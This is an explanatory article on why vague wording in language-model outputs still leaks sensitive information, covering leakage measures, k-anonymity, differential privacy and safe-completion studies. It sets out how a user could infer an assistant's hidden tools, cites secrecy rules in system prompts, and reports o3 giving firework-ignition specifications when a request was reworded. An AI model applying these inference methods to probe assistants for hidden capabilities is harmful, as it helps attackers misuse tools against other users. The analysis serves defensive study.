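# Semantic Obfuscation in Language Model Outputs: Why Vague Descriptions Still Reveal Sensitive Capabilities

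## What semantic obfuscation is and where it is used

In semantic obfuscation, a language model or the software around it describes something sensitive in vague terms instead of naming it. Operators use this method to withhold dangerous techniques, an assistant's internal workings, or the identity of a person or organisation without refusing a question outright. But a vague description still carries information, and a reader who knows something about the subject can often work out what it refers to.

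For example, a company's customer-service assistant might be able to look up orders, correct addresses and close accounts. The company worries that anyone who learnt of the account-closing tool would try to get the assistant to use it on somebody else's account, so it forbids the assistant to name the tool in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model, which users normally do not see). When a user asks what the assistant can do, it replies that it has "a function that changes customer records". This is true, but it could also describe other actions, such as merging duplicate entries or moving a customer to another tariff. The account-closing tool is the *sensitive element*, which the output should not reveal, and the reply is a *generalised description* of it. The *candidate set* is all the possibilities that fit everything the user has seen. The reply's *leakage* is how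 much it improves the user's chance of guessing correctly, and it can often be expressed as a number.

The term "semantic obfuscation" has no settled definition. *SoK* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how language models leak meanings as well as exact words, mentions it in passing as an underexplored defence but does not define it. Many security papers use "obfuscation" to mean nearly the opposite, where a user disguises a harmful request to get it past a filter. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for screening prompts, uses "obfuscated attack" only for ciphers, encodings and similar disguises. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also counts plain rewording of a malicious prompt as obfuscation, if the rewording keeps the intent.

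Defenders also use "obfuscation" to mean different things. *Anti-adversarial Learning* (2025) describes a tool, PromptObfus, that replaces sensitive words in a user's prompt with words that are distant in meaning but don't affect the task. *PromptPET* (Yang, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) lists four "obfuscation actions", one of which keeps the sensitive phrase and adds a decoy. A user who wants a therapist appears to want a dentist as well, and the software discards the part of the answer about dentists. Both tools alter what a user sends to a chatbot, to hide information from the company that runs it. Much of the evidence on vague wording comes from work of this kind. An assistant's answer goes the other way, from chatbot to user, but its reader has much the same task, which is to recover something specific from a text that someone has made less specific.

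### Deletion, generalisation and substitution

The simplest form is deletion. The assistant lists order look-ups and address corrections but leaves out account closures. This discloses the least explicitly, but the omission can still be informative. A customer who has heard that the company closes accounts by chat will notice that closures are missing from the list.

Generalisation replaces the sensitive element with a broader category, as the reply about customer records does. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026), for example, "Project Titan" becomes "a strategic internal initiative". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that the purpose is to make a piece of information fit several people instead of one, as when an age band of 20 to 30 replaces an exact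 age.

Substitution replaces a name with a placeholder or a neutral phrase, such as "[REDACTED]" or "an internal tool". This keeps the sentence grammatical and leaves the rest of it unchanged. An assistant that writes "I will use an internal tool to close your account" hides the tool's name but still reveals that it can close accounts.

All three can leave the text truthful. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) explicitly aims to keep sanitized documents about people faithful to the originals. Yang and colleagues also consider replacing a detail with a false one, so that a user in Mountain View appears to live in Palo Alto. That may be harmless when users do it to protect themselves, but a company whose assistant described its own tools falsely would be deceiving its customers. Semantic obfuscation, as a defence for outputs, must therefore use statements that are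 vague but true.

How much protection generalisation gives depends on what else belongs to the category. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) offers a formal version of the idea. Take a text T containing either of two entities, e₀ or e₁, from the same class, and let Π be the procedure that replaces the entity with the name of its class. An attacker A reads the result and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The procedure counts as secure if the verdict hardly depends on which entity the text contained:

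|Pr[A(Π(T with e₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(Π(T with e₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε, for a negligible ε.

The paper's argument for security depends on the class being large. "A person" could stand for any of a great many names, but a customer-service assistant may have only four or five tools that change customer records. The reply in the example could meet the formal condition perfectly, since each tool would produce the same words, and a user guessing at random would still be right a quarter or a fifth of the time. The condition also compares texts that differ only in the entity, whereas in real conversations the surrounding sentences usually fit one candidate better than the others.

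### What a text states and what a reader can infer

Ma and colleagues give an example that separates the two kinds of content. A model has learnt a password containing the date 2000-04-01. It writes that the password's owner tends to combine her birth year with a date in spring. A search of the text for "2000-04-01" finds nothing, but a reader who knows the woman's birth year has about ninety dates to try.

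A keyword check compares a text with a list of forbidden words or patterns, so it can catch only what the text states. The security company Escape's *LLM tool exposure* describes a check of this kind, in which a scanner asks an assistant to list its tools and their schemas, the machine-readable definitions of what each tool does and what inputs it takes. The scanner raises an alarm if the response contains a complete definition (name, description and parameters) or at least two strings such as "tool_calls". This rule is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but it would miss "a function that changes customer records", no matter how much the person who asked learned from it.

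More elaborate filters recognise names, places and organisations from their form and their position in a sentence, but they have the same problem. Yang and colleagues consider a user who mentions a recent diagnosis of depression and asks for a therapist nearby. If a filter removes "depression", the mention of a recent diagnosis and the request for a therapist still point to the user's mental health. Yang and colleagues also had a model build advertising profiles from prompts with the personal identifiers removed, and it recovered an average of 1.93 profile labels per prompt.

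Grötzner and Tippe measured the gap for trade secrets, which have no standard format for a pattern to match. Conventional pattern matching neutralised the risk in fewer than 5% of cases. Their own system, in which a large language model reasons step by step about what a reader could deduce and then rewrites the text, did so in 90%. That figure deserves some caution, because the system counts a text as safe when at least five real people or things would fit it, and the model itself estimates that number. Still, generous estimates alone can hardly explain such a large difference. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that word-level methods give users a false sense of security. More than half of the 31 prompt-protection papers they reviewed did not discuss limitations.

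The same gap appears when a model itself withholds information. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave models interview transcripts without names and asked who the speaker was. Each transcript was synthetic but based on public information about a real person, so the correct answer was known. An instruction in the system prompt to respect privacy cut the models' accuracy at naming the speaker from 75.1% to 21.6%. Yet of the responses that withheld the name, 58% still described the details that set the person apart, and in 37% the model had already come across the name in its web searches. The details in such a response would give a reader a good start on identifying the person.

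### Where operators use it

The first setting is answers on dangerous topics. A model might describe the manufacture of a toxic compound only as "a reaction between two industrial chemicals". Many questions on these topics are *dual-use requests*, which have both a plausible legitimate purpose and a plausible harmful one, so a general answer can help a chemistry student more than a refusal would. Safe completion, a method of training models to give the most useful answer that stays safe, encourages such answers. However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk.

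Assistants also use vague wording about themselves, and in this case the sensitive element is in the model's prompt. A language model can only produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the model uses a tool by writing a call with the right parameters, which the surrounding software then executes. The prompt therefore has to describe when the tool applies and how to call it. If the company in the example wants its assistant to close accounts, it has to describe the account-closing tool in the prompt.

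So operators add secrecy instructions to their system prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of system prompts and what users think of them, includes a prompt that forbids revealing the instructions "under NO circumstances". The security company Invicti goes further and specifies a vague reply. Its *LLM Tool Usage Exposure* recommends a system prompt that tells an assistant to give "only high-level, user-facing feature descriptions" when asked about its tools, because a list of tools helps an attacker plan. Invicti also recommends other measures, including logging repeated questions and giving the model only the tools it needs.

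The third setting is text about people and organisations, such as interview transcripts or internal company documents, that someone wants to publish or send to an outside model with the identifying details removed. Researchers have measured inference most closely in this setting because they can check a guess about a person against a known identity.

### The reader

Whether a description protects anything depends on who reads it. The ICO asks organisations to test anonymised data against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone, can use the internet and public records, and is willing to make enquiries. It now lists AI chatbots among the intruder's likely resources. Grötzner and Tippe also assume a motivated intruder, who can search commercial registers and social media but cannot access private databases such as police records.

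Some readers know more than the general public. The ICO gives the example of an employee who sees an absence statistic and realises that it refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave. Similarly, a former member of the support team would know what the customer-service assistant's tools do, and a customer who once closed an account through the chat window would know that the assistant can close accounts. The operator cannot edit this *background knowledge* because it lies outside the output.

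The legal standard is too lenient to borrow on one point. The ICO holds that an educated guess about a person, even a correct one, is not by itself a disclosure, because data protection law requires some degree of certainty. But a reader can often test a guess about a capability. A user who suspects that the assistant can close accounts can ask it to close one, and may lose nothing if the guess is wrong.

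The number of attempts also matters. Yang and colleagues exclude from their threat model a reader who compares many prompts from the same person over time, which they regard as a realistic attack but a separate problem. That problem is hard to set aside for an assistant open to the public, since asking again takes only a few seconds. Repetition matters even when it is slow. In an example from the ICO, a researcher requests statistics about a public programme every year. The authority releases them three times but refuses the fourth request, even though the wording of the statistics may not have changed. It refuses because the programme has shrunk, a high-profile event has given people a motive to identify the participants, and press coverage has put more information into the public domain.

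Finally, the reader may have a search engine, a second model, or both. Wen and Li ran four models with and without web search on 822 transcripts. With search, every model found a larger share of the people and gave more reliable answers. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models identified them more than 88% of the time. Without search, three of the four models identified between 15% and 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. One of them, Kimi K3, made confident identifications far less often without search, but more than 93% of those were correct. The people behind the transcripts had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages, which makes them easier to find than most, so the percentages do not carry over to the general population, though the benefit of search probably does.

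The company should therefore consider what a customer could learn in an afternoon with a search engine and another firm's chatbot. The customer can look up which software the support team uses, ask the chatbot what functions such software usually offers for changing customer records, and then return to the assistant and ask whether a customer can undo the change it makes.

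## Why a general description narrows the possibilities

Suppose the customer's research produces a list of 64 functions that a customer-service assistant might have. The customer knows that the assistant has one unnamed tool and has no reason to think any of the 64 functions is more likely than another, so a guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. The customer then asks about the tool, and the assistant replies that it has "a function that changes customer records". Only eight functions on the list do that, including account closing, so the reply raises the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 8 without naming the tool.

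### Leakage in bits

Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, have turned this reasoning into a general measure. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, begin with the reader's *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible value of the secret before the reader sees any output. They assume that the reader also knows how the system works, meaning how likely each output is for each secret. The reader can then use Bayes' rule to work out the *posterior*, the probabilities after an output. For a tool x and a description y,

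p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y).

In the example, p(x) is 1/64 for every tool. If the assistant uses this description for all eight record-changing tools and for no others, p(y | x) is 1 for those eight and 0 for the other 56. The probability of the description, p(y), is 8/64. The posterior is therefore 1/8 for each of the eight tools and 0 for the rest. The candidate set contains every tool with a posterior above zero.

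A reader with one guess does best to name the likeliest candidate, so the chance of success equals the largest probability in the distribution. *Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of that chance after the output divided by the chance before it:

leakage = log₂[(1/8) / (1/64)] = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Every bit doubles the chance of a correct guess. Naming the tool outright would leak 6 bits, since 64 is 2⁶.

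The vague reply reveals half as much as the name would when measured in bits, but that measure makes the reply look worse than it is. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines leakage both as a ratio and as a difference, called additive leakage. By the additive measure, the vague reply raises the chance of a correct guess by 11 percentage points, and the name would raise it by another 87.5 points.

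A reader can also guess correctly without any leakage. *Self-Defense* (2024), a paper on hiding which websites a person visits, gives the example of an attacker who guesses a password, either because the system leaked information about it or because the user chose a weak one. Similarly, if every customer already knows that the assistant can close accounts, the ratio is 1 and the leakage is 0 bits, but the wording protects nothing. An operator therefore needs to know both the leakage, which measures how much the wording helps the reader, and the reader's final chance of guessing correctly.

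Alvim and colleagues calculate leakage for a whole system from the reader's average chance of success over all possible outputs. If the assistant sorts the 64 tools into eight categories of eight, the system leaks 3 bits, the same as the single reply. When the tools are equally likely, this figure depends only on the number of categories, so it stays at 3 bits for any eight categories, however unequal. But a category of two tools leaks 5 bits whenever the assistant uses it, and an operator who looked only at the system-wide figure would not notice.

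The figure for a single reply has a different defect, which Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) aim to correct in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*. Suppose a customer assigns a probability of 7/8 to the hidden tool being one that looks up orders, and 1/16 to each of two tools that change records. The reply about changing records rules out the order look-up and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. The customer's chance of a correct guess appears to fall from 7/8 to 1/2, so the formula gives a leakage of about −0.8 bits, although the customer has learned a good deal. Soares and colleagues explain that the prior both determines the customer's guess and serves as the standard for judging it. They separate these roles and judge the guess against the best information available about what actually happened. By that standard, the old guess was certain to fail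 and the new one succeeds half the time, so the reply improved the customer's chance of guessing correctly.

### Counting candidates

Operators may find it easier to count candidates than to estimate probabilities. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) based a privacy standard on such a count. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers the supposedly anonymous medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. Six voters shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postal district. The medical records contained the same three details, so anyone with the voter list could pick out his records.

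A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of the attributes that outsiders could look up elsewhere appears in at least k records. Publishers usually achieve this by generalising, such as by giving only the year of birth and the first four digits of a postal code. Someone who links the table to a voter list will find at least k matching records for anyone in the table. The reply about customer records protects the hidden tool in a similar way, with k equal to 8. Grötzner and Tippe's test is the same type of rule, requiring at least five real people or things to fit a text.

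If all k candidates are equally likely, the reader has a 1/k chance of guessing correctly. But Sweeney acknowledges that k-anonymity protects only against linking of this kind, and that other inferences may still identify people. Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues showed in *ℓ-Diversity* (2006) how easily some of those inferences succeed.

### When all the candidates share the property that matters

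In one of their examples, Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to hospital and wants to know what is wrong with him. The hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table of its patients. Alice knows Bob's age and postal code, so she can narrow his record down to four. All four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis anyway. Sweeney's own sample table, in which k is 2, has the same weakness, because in two of its five groups every patient has the same complaint.

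Machanavajjhala and colleagues also found the problem in real data. From 4.6 million sales records of the retailer Lands' End, they generated all the 3-anonymous tables that used no more generalisation than necessary. Two of the three tables revealed the sensitive attribute, a cost sorted into 147 bands, for more than 1,000 records. The groups that revealed it contained over 100 records on average, so even a large candidate set had not helped. In US census data, eight of the nine minimal 6-anonymous tables had the same flaw when the sensitive attribute was one of two salary classes, but only one table in twelve did when it was occupation, which had 41 possible values. A property with few possible values is therefore hard to hide by adding candidates.

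Permission to change customer records is a property of this kind, since a tool either has it or does not. The reply raised the probability that the hidden tool had this permission from 8 in 64, or 12.5%, to 100%. An attacker who wants to tamper with somebody else's account may not care whether the tool closes it or merges it with another, and can start trying requests at once. The eight candidates probably also have things in common that the reply did not mention, such as needing a customer number.

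Min-entropy leakage barely reflects this. A customer who guessed that the tool could *not* change records would be right seven times out of eight, so certainty adds only about 0.2 bits. The usual formula values all correct guesses equally, but for this attacker a correct "yes" is worth far more than a correct "no". Alvim and colleagues account for this with a *gain function*, which assigns a value to each action the reader might take for each possible secret. The function can also represent a reader who wants only part of the secret, or who gets three guesses instead of one. An operator should therefore decide what an attacker would want to know before calculating how much a description leaks.

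### When the reader can rule some out

Alice also has a pen friend, Umeko, in the same hospital. Umeko's group in the table contains two patients with heart disease and two with a viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko almost certainly has a viral infection. The table did not contain the fact about heart disease, and the hospital may not have known that Alice knew it.

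Machanavajjhala and colleagues propose *ℓ-diversity* as a remedy, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. A reader then needs ℓ − 1 damaging facts to rule out all but one value. The publisher decides how many such facts the table should withstand, without having to predict what they are. In a 3-diverse version of the hospital table, Bob's group includes cancer, heart disease and a viral infection, so Alice can no longer tell which he has.

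This count assumes that each fact removes a single value, but a fact about something else can remove several. Machanavajjhala and colleagues describe a group of four records, one of them Bob's, with two sensitive attributes that each take three values. Learning that Bob does not have one particular value of the first attribute reveals his value of the second. Similarly, suppose six of the eight record-changing functions involve payments. If the customer knows the assistant never handles payments, that one fact reduces the eight candidates to two.

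Background knowledge also changes the number of bits leaked. This customer could already have crossed six functions off the original list, leaving 58. The reply raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 58 to 1 in 2, a leakage of almost 4.9 bits. A different customer might already have known that the tool was one of 16, including all eight that change records. For that customer, the same reply leaks only 1 bit. Because leakage depends on the reader as well as the text, an operator cannot look up a fixed figure for a description.

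Someone publishing a table can check for overlap with outside sources more easily than an assistant can. Sweeney assumes that the data holder can identify which attributes also appear in those sources, and concedes that the protection weakens if the holder misjudges this. A hospital, for example, can check each column of its table against a voter list. An assistant has no fixed set of attributes to check, since any phrase in a conversation may match something the reader knows.

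### When one candidate is far likelier than the rest

The requirement that values be "well represented" addresses a separate weakness. Suppose that complaints on the internet have led the customer to think account closing is 13 times as likely as any other function on the list. Before the reply, that guess has a 13 in 76 chance of being right, or 17%. The reply rules out 56 of the other functions, which leaves eight candidates, as before, but raises the chance to 13 in 20, or 65%. The leakage is only 1.9 bits, compared with 3 bits in the original example, because the customer started with a better guess.

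Machanavajjhala and colleagues offer two ways to make "well represented" precise. One uses Shannon entropy, a measure of average uncertainty, and requires each group to have an entropy of at least log ℓ, the entropy of ℓ equally common values. The customer can guess the secret 65% of the time, yet applying this test to the eight tools with these probabilities gives an ℓ of nearly 4, which makes the secret look fairly safe. Alvim and colleagues warn that entropy can be arbitrarily high even when one value is very likely.

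The other version directly limits how often the most common value can occur. In its simplest form, with ℓ equal to 2, the most common value must occur less than c times as often as all the others combined, where the publisher chooses c. If c is 1, every value must make up less than half of the group. The eight tools fail this test because account closing has a weight of 13 and the other seven have a combined weight of 7. The direct limit is better for hidden capabilities because an attacker often needs only one good guess.

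### Vague wording as a signal

A reader can learn from the choice to be vague as well as from the content of the description. Suppose 5% of an assistant's topics are sensitive, and it uses vague wording for 90% of these and for 10% of the others, where it may simply lack a precise answer. Out of 1,000 topics, 45 of the 50 sensitive ones and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones get a vague answer. A vague answer therefore raises the probability that the topic is sensitive from 5% to about 32% (45 of 140 vague answers), while a precise answer lowers it to about 0.6% (5 of 860 precise answers).

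Min-entropy leakage does not capture this signal. It is 0 bits because the reader's best guess about any single topic is "not sensitive" both before and after a vague answer, and over all topics that guess is still right 95% of the time. But the vague answer is very useful to a reader looking for sensitive topics to investigate. If a follow-up question is worth asking only when the topic has more than a 10% chance of being sensitive, an increase from 5% to 32% makes the question worth asking.

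The signal can also reduce the number of candidates. If the assistant names its tools for correcting addresses and merging duplicate entries, a customer can assume that the unnamed "function that changes customer records" is neither of these. If it names five of the eight candidates, three remain, and the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 3. The five names are harmless in themselves, but they make the vague description more revealing.

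To remove the signal, the assistant would have to be vague equally often about sensitive and ordinary topics. As Alvim and colleagues note, a system leaks nothing only if the probability of each output is the same for every secret. If the assistant in the example gave vague answers on half of its ordinary topics, a vague answer would still raise the probability of a sensitive topic from 5% to almost 9%, and half of the harmless questions would get worse answers than necessary. The signal is weaker for a reader who does not know how often the assistant is vague, but a user can roughly estimate this by asking about obviously harmless topics.

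### Why no useful release is safe against every reader

An operator who has dealt with all these problems still cannot list everything readers might know. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard, that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) showed that meeting this standard is impossible in general, a result from joint work with Moni Naor.

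Dwork gives the example of a database that lists the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose a reader knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact alone reveals little, but a reader who also has the database can work out Gross's exact height, whether or not she is in it.

The proof generalises this by using the information in the release as a key. In the simplest case, the secret is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the release gives the answer to another, which the reader could only have guessed at even odds. The reader already knows whether the two answers are the same, but can't learn anything about the secret from that until the release supplies the second answer. For example, a former employee might tell a customer that the assistant can close accounts if and only if the support line opens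 on Sundays. Once the assistant tells the customer whether the line opens on Sundays, the customer knows whether the assistant can close accounts, although the assistant has not described that tool even vaguely. The full proof extends the method to longer secrets and to releases that contain some random error.

The argument assumes that the release is useful, meaning that readers learn answers from it that they could not have predicted. The result therefore does not apply to a database that always returns an empty answer. The argument also assumes that the release offers some protection, so that a reader without side information would rarely discover the secret. Finally, the side information must fit the data, and in the proof it comes from a source with full access to the database. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) call the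 resulting adversary "arguably contrived" and say that nobody should abandon disclosure limitation because of it.

A general description can therefore still offer some protection despite the theorem. The theorem proves that dangerous side information exists for any useful release, but not that any actual reader has it, or how much a typical reader would learn. A company would not stop publishing its opening hours because of the former employee's tip. The reply about customer records still leaves most customers with several candidate tools, which is better protection than naming the tool. But an operator cannot promise that a useful description is safe against everyone, and has to specify which readers it should protect against and what they are likely to know.

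Dwork's own response was to replace the absolute standard with a relative one. A randomised procedure K satisfies *differential privacy* if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε equal to 0.1, adding or removing one person's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. Gross's height could still be revealed, but not because Gross had taken part. The method works well for statistics about many people, since one person changes a count by at most 1 and a little random noise can hide the difference. It doesn't suit a description of a single tool. If the assistant gained or lost the ability to close accounts, a truthful description of that ability would have to change completely. An operator can still ask how much an output adds to what the reader already knew, and leakage in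 bits measures this kind of gain.

### What a description with no leakage would say

Dwork compares the problem to encryption, where the recipient has a key and an eavesdropper doesn't, so only the recipient can read the message. A database has no such key to separate its users from its attackers, and neither does an assistant that answers everyone in the same words. A customer who wants to close their own account and one who wants to close somebody else's receive the same reply and can draw the same conclusions from it.

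The operator can choose how specific the reply should be. With the original 64 equally likely functions, the options might look like this:

| Reply | Functions that fit | Chance of a correct guess | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a function" | 64 | 1 in 64 | 0 bits |
| "a function that changes customer records" | 8 | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| "a function that opens or closes accounts" | 2 | 1 in 2 | 5 bits |
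| "a function that closes accounts" | 1 | certain | 6 bits |

Honest customers and attackers both learn more from each row than from the one above it. The operator can sometimes improve this tradeoff by choosing a different category. Suppose that 16 of the 64 functions, including account closing, require a code from the customer's phone, and that four of those 16 change records. The reply "a function that needs a code from your phone" leaks 2 bits about the tool. It raises the probability that the tool can change records from 12.5% to only 25%, and an honest customer learns to have their phone ready.

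Even this reply is useful only because it fits some functions and not others. To keep every reader from learning anything about the tool, the assistant would have to give a reply that was equally likely whichever tool it had. "A function" is such a reply, so a customer who asks what the assistant can do also learns nothing about the tool from it.

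## High-level answers to dangerous requests

When the sensitive element is a dangerous technique, the user has usually named the subject in the question but may lack a method that works. A model can refuse to supply one, explain it in full, or describe it in general terms. Since August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give general answers to many dual-use requests, as part of safe completion. In the company's own tests, this made models both safer and more helpful. But in a benchmark published in 2026, general answers on risky topics were unsafe more than half the time, and models did much better when they answered a safer, related question instead.

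### How safe completion works

OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide from the request alone whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that rewording a request could easily change that decision. They asked o3, one of these models, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full and recommended parts when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the request began with a question about how to light the compound.

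Choosing between complying and refusing also works poorly for dual-use requests, because the model must treat a student and an attacker who send the same question the same way. Yuan and colleagues argue that many such questions can be answered safely at a high level, and that an answer becomes dangerous only when it is detailed enough to act on. They therefore train the model to judge its answer instead of the user's intent.

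The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that contain reasoning based on a written safety policy, followed by one of three responses. It answers harmless questions directly. If the policy restricts a subject but doesn't ban it, the model gives "high-level, non-operational" guidance. Otherwise it declines, gives a short reason and suggests alternatives.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each one. Grading models score the answer's safety, s, and its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

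r = h × s.

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety. Its reward is the product of the two, 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.1. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards general answers. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safer alternative, so a model can earn a high reward without answering the original question.

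Much therefore depends on what the safety grader counts as unsafe. For illicit behaviour, OpenAI's test is now "meaningful facilitation", meaning that an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting and targeted ideas can all count as meaningful facilitation, but the policy allows more general help. For example, a model may give a broad overview of commonly known car theft methods, but should refuse if the user states an intention to do harm. If the policy wrongly treats some kind of general answer as safe, the answer loses no reward, and training will encourage the model to give more like it.

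### What OpenAI reported

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They first compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious prompts. In a second comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. These models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe completion may not explain all of the improvement.

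The researchers used 620 prompts for a case study in biology. A fully detailed answer to most of them could help someone cause biological harm, while some only looked dangerous. The two versions of the controlled model were equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about 0.5 points more helpful. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe. Similarly, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

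Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic graders. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

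This is good evidence for safe completion as a whole, but much weaker evidence for high-level answers. Most of the safety scores came from graders that applied OpenAI's policy, which allows such answers. The human reviewers and the severity grader didn't use the policy, but their results don't separate high-level answers from direct answers and refusals. Some of the improvement may also have come from redirecting users. When asked the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give specifications, pointed to official standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draw up a checklist for suppliers. The checklist is closer to *reframing*, where a model gives concrete help with a safer, related task, than to a vague account of how to light the compound.

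### Safe completion in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes how the company applies the method. OpenAI classed general explanations and "conceptual overviews" of biology as low-risk if they would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work. It counted a "safely high level" answer to a dual-use question as a success. But it wrote that it did not rely on training alone, and it added a separate system to check answers.

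By September 2026, OpenAI had named its main measure of model safety after safe completion. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, still called the measure "not unsafe", meaning the share of answers that broke no policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it the "safe completion rate", which also covers a model's actions. Under either name, a refusal counts as a success, so a high rate does not show how often a model gives high-level answers or how much those answers disclose.

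On dual-use biology prompts, the score fell from 0.955 for GPT-5.4 to 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 0.970 for GPT-6 Astra. The fall came with a large gain in usefulness. GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals on 69.6% of benign biology prompts, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also varies how much help it gives different users. It trained Astra with a stricter boundary for high-risk situations, so the model uses safe completion for more dual-use prompts. Separate monitors block some help with laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, but vetted researchers can apply for fuller answers. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2's boundaries for high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safety training).

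The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This count includes "soft" refusals, which reply without substantively answering. SecureBio had noted in its earlier test that the remaining answers could differ considerably in risk, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

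### How OpenSafeIntent compared the alternatives

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined high-level answers separately. Their benchmark contains 115 sets of prompts, each built around a single task. Every set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the request, meant to differ only in the user's apparent intent. Each set also has four paraphrases of the dual-use version, bringing the total to 805 prompts.

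GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and agreed that the three versions always shared a topic. On average, they accepted 97.8% of the dual-use prompts as dual-use.

Uppaal and colleagues ran 20 models on the benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses for harm and helpfulness. They sorted the responses to dual-use prompts into four modes: refusals, high-level answers that stayed on the original topic, direct answers, and concrete answers to a safer, reframed task. Averaged over the models, the results were:

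| Response mode | Share of responses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |
| Concrete answer to a reframed task | 54.18% | 18.65% |

Refusals made up the remaining 2% or so, too few to give a useful rate.

Leaving out the details therefore did not visibly improve safety. The figures are not enough to conclude that high-level answers are worse than direct ones, because 20 models answering 115 prompts would produce only about 500 responses of each kind, many of them to the same prompts. The gap between high-level and reframed answers is much larger, at almost 40 percentage points. Multiplying each mode's share of responses by its unsafe rate suggests that high-level answers made up 22% of all responses but about 37% of the unsafe ones.

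The safer answers were nearly as useful. Uppaal and colleagues scored utility from 0 to 1, with unsafe answers getting 0. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower on average. By the same rough multiplication, about two-thirds of the safe responses to dual-use prompts were reframed, so reframing probably preserves most of the helpfulness in many cases.

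### Why removing the steps may not be enough

Suppose a café stamps a card for every coffee and gives the tenth one free. Someone asks a chatbot how customers cheat such schemes. The person might own the café or want free coffee. A cheat could copy the stamp, ask a friend behind the counter for extra stamps, hand in the same card twice, or print new cards.

A high-level answer might be that most losses come from copied stamps, because cafés tend to buy standard designs. This contains no instructions, but a cheat can learn from it which method to choose and why it works. The remaining step, buying a similar stamp, is obvious. If the cheat had thought the four methods equally likely to be the best, the answer leaks 2 bits, the same as naming the best method outright.

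A model that reframes the request would explain how to protect the scheme. It might advise the café to use an unusual hole punch, have staff initial each stamp, destroy redeemed cards, and compare the number of free coffees with sales. The owner can do all this the same day. A cheat can infer some weaknesses from the list, but the list doesn't single out the best one to exploit. Reframing can therefore still leak information, especially to a reader who had not thought of the weaknesses.

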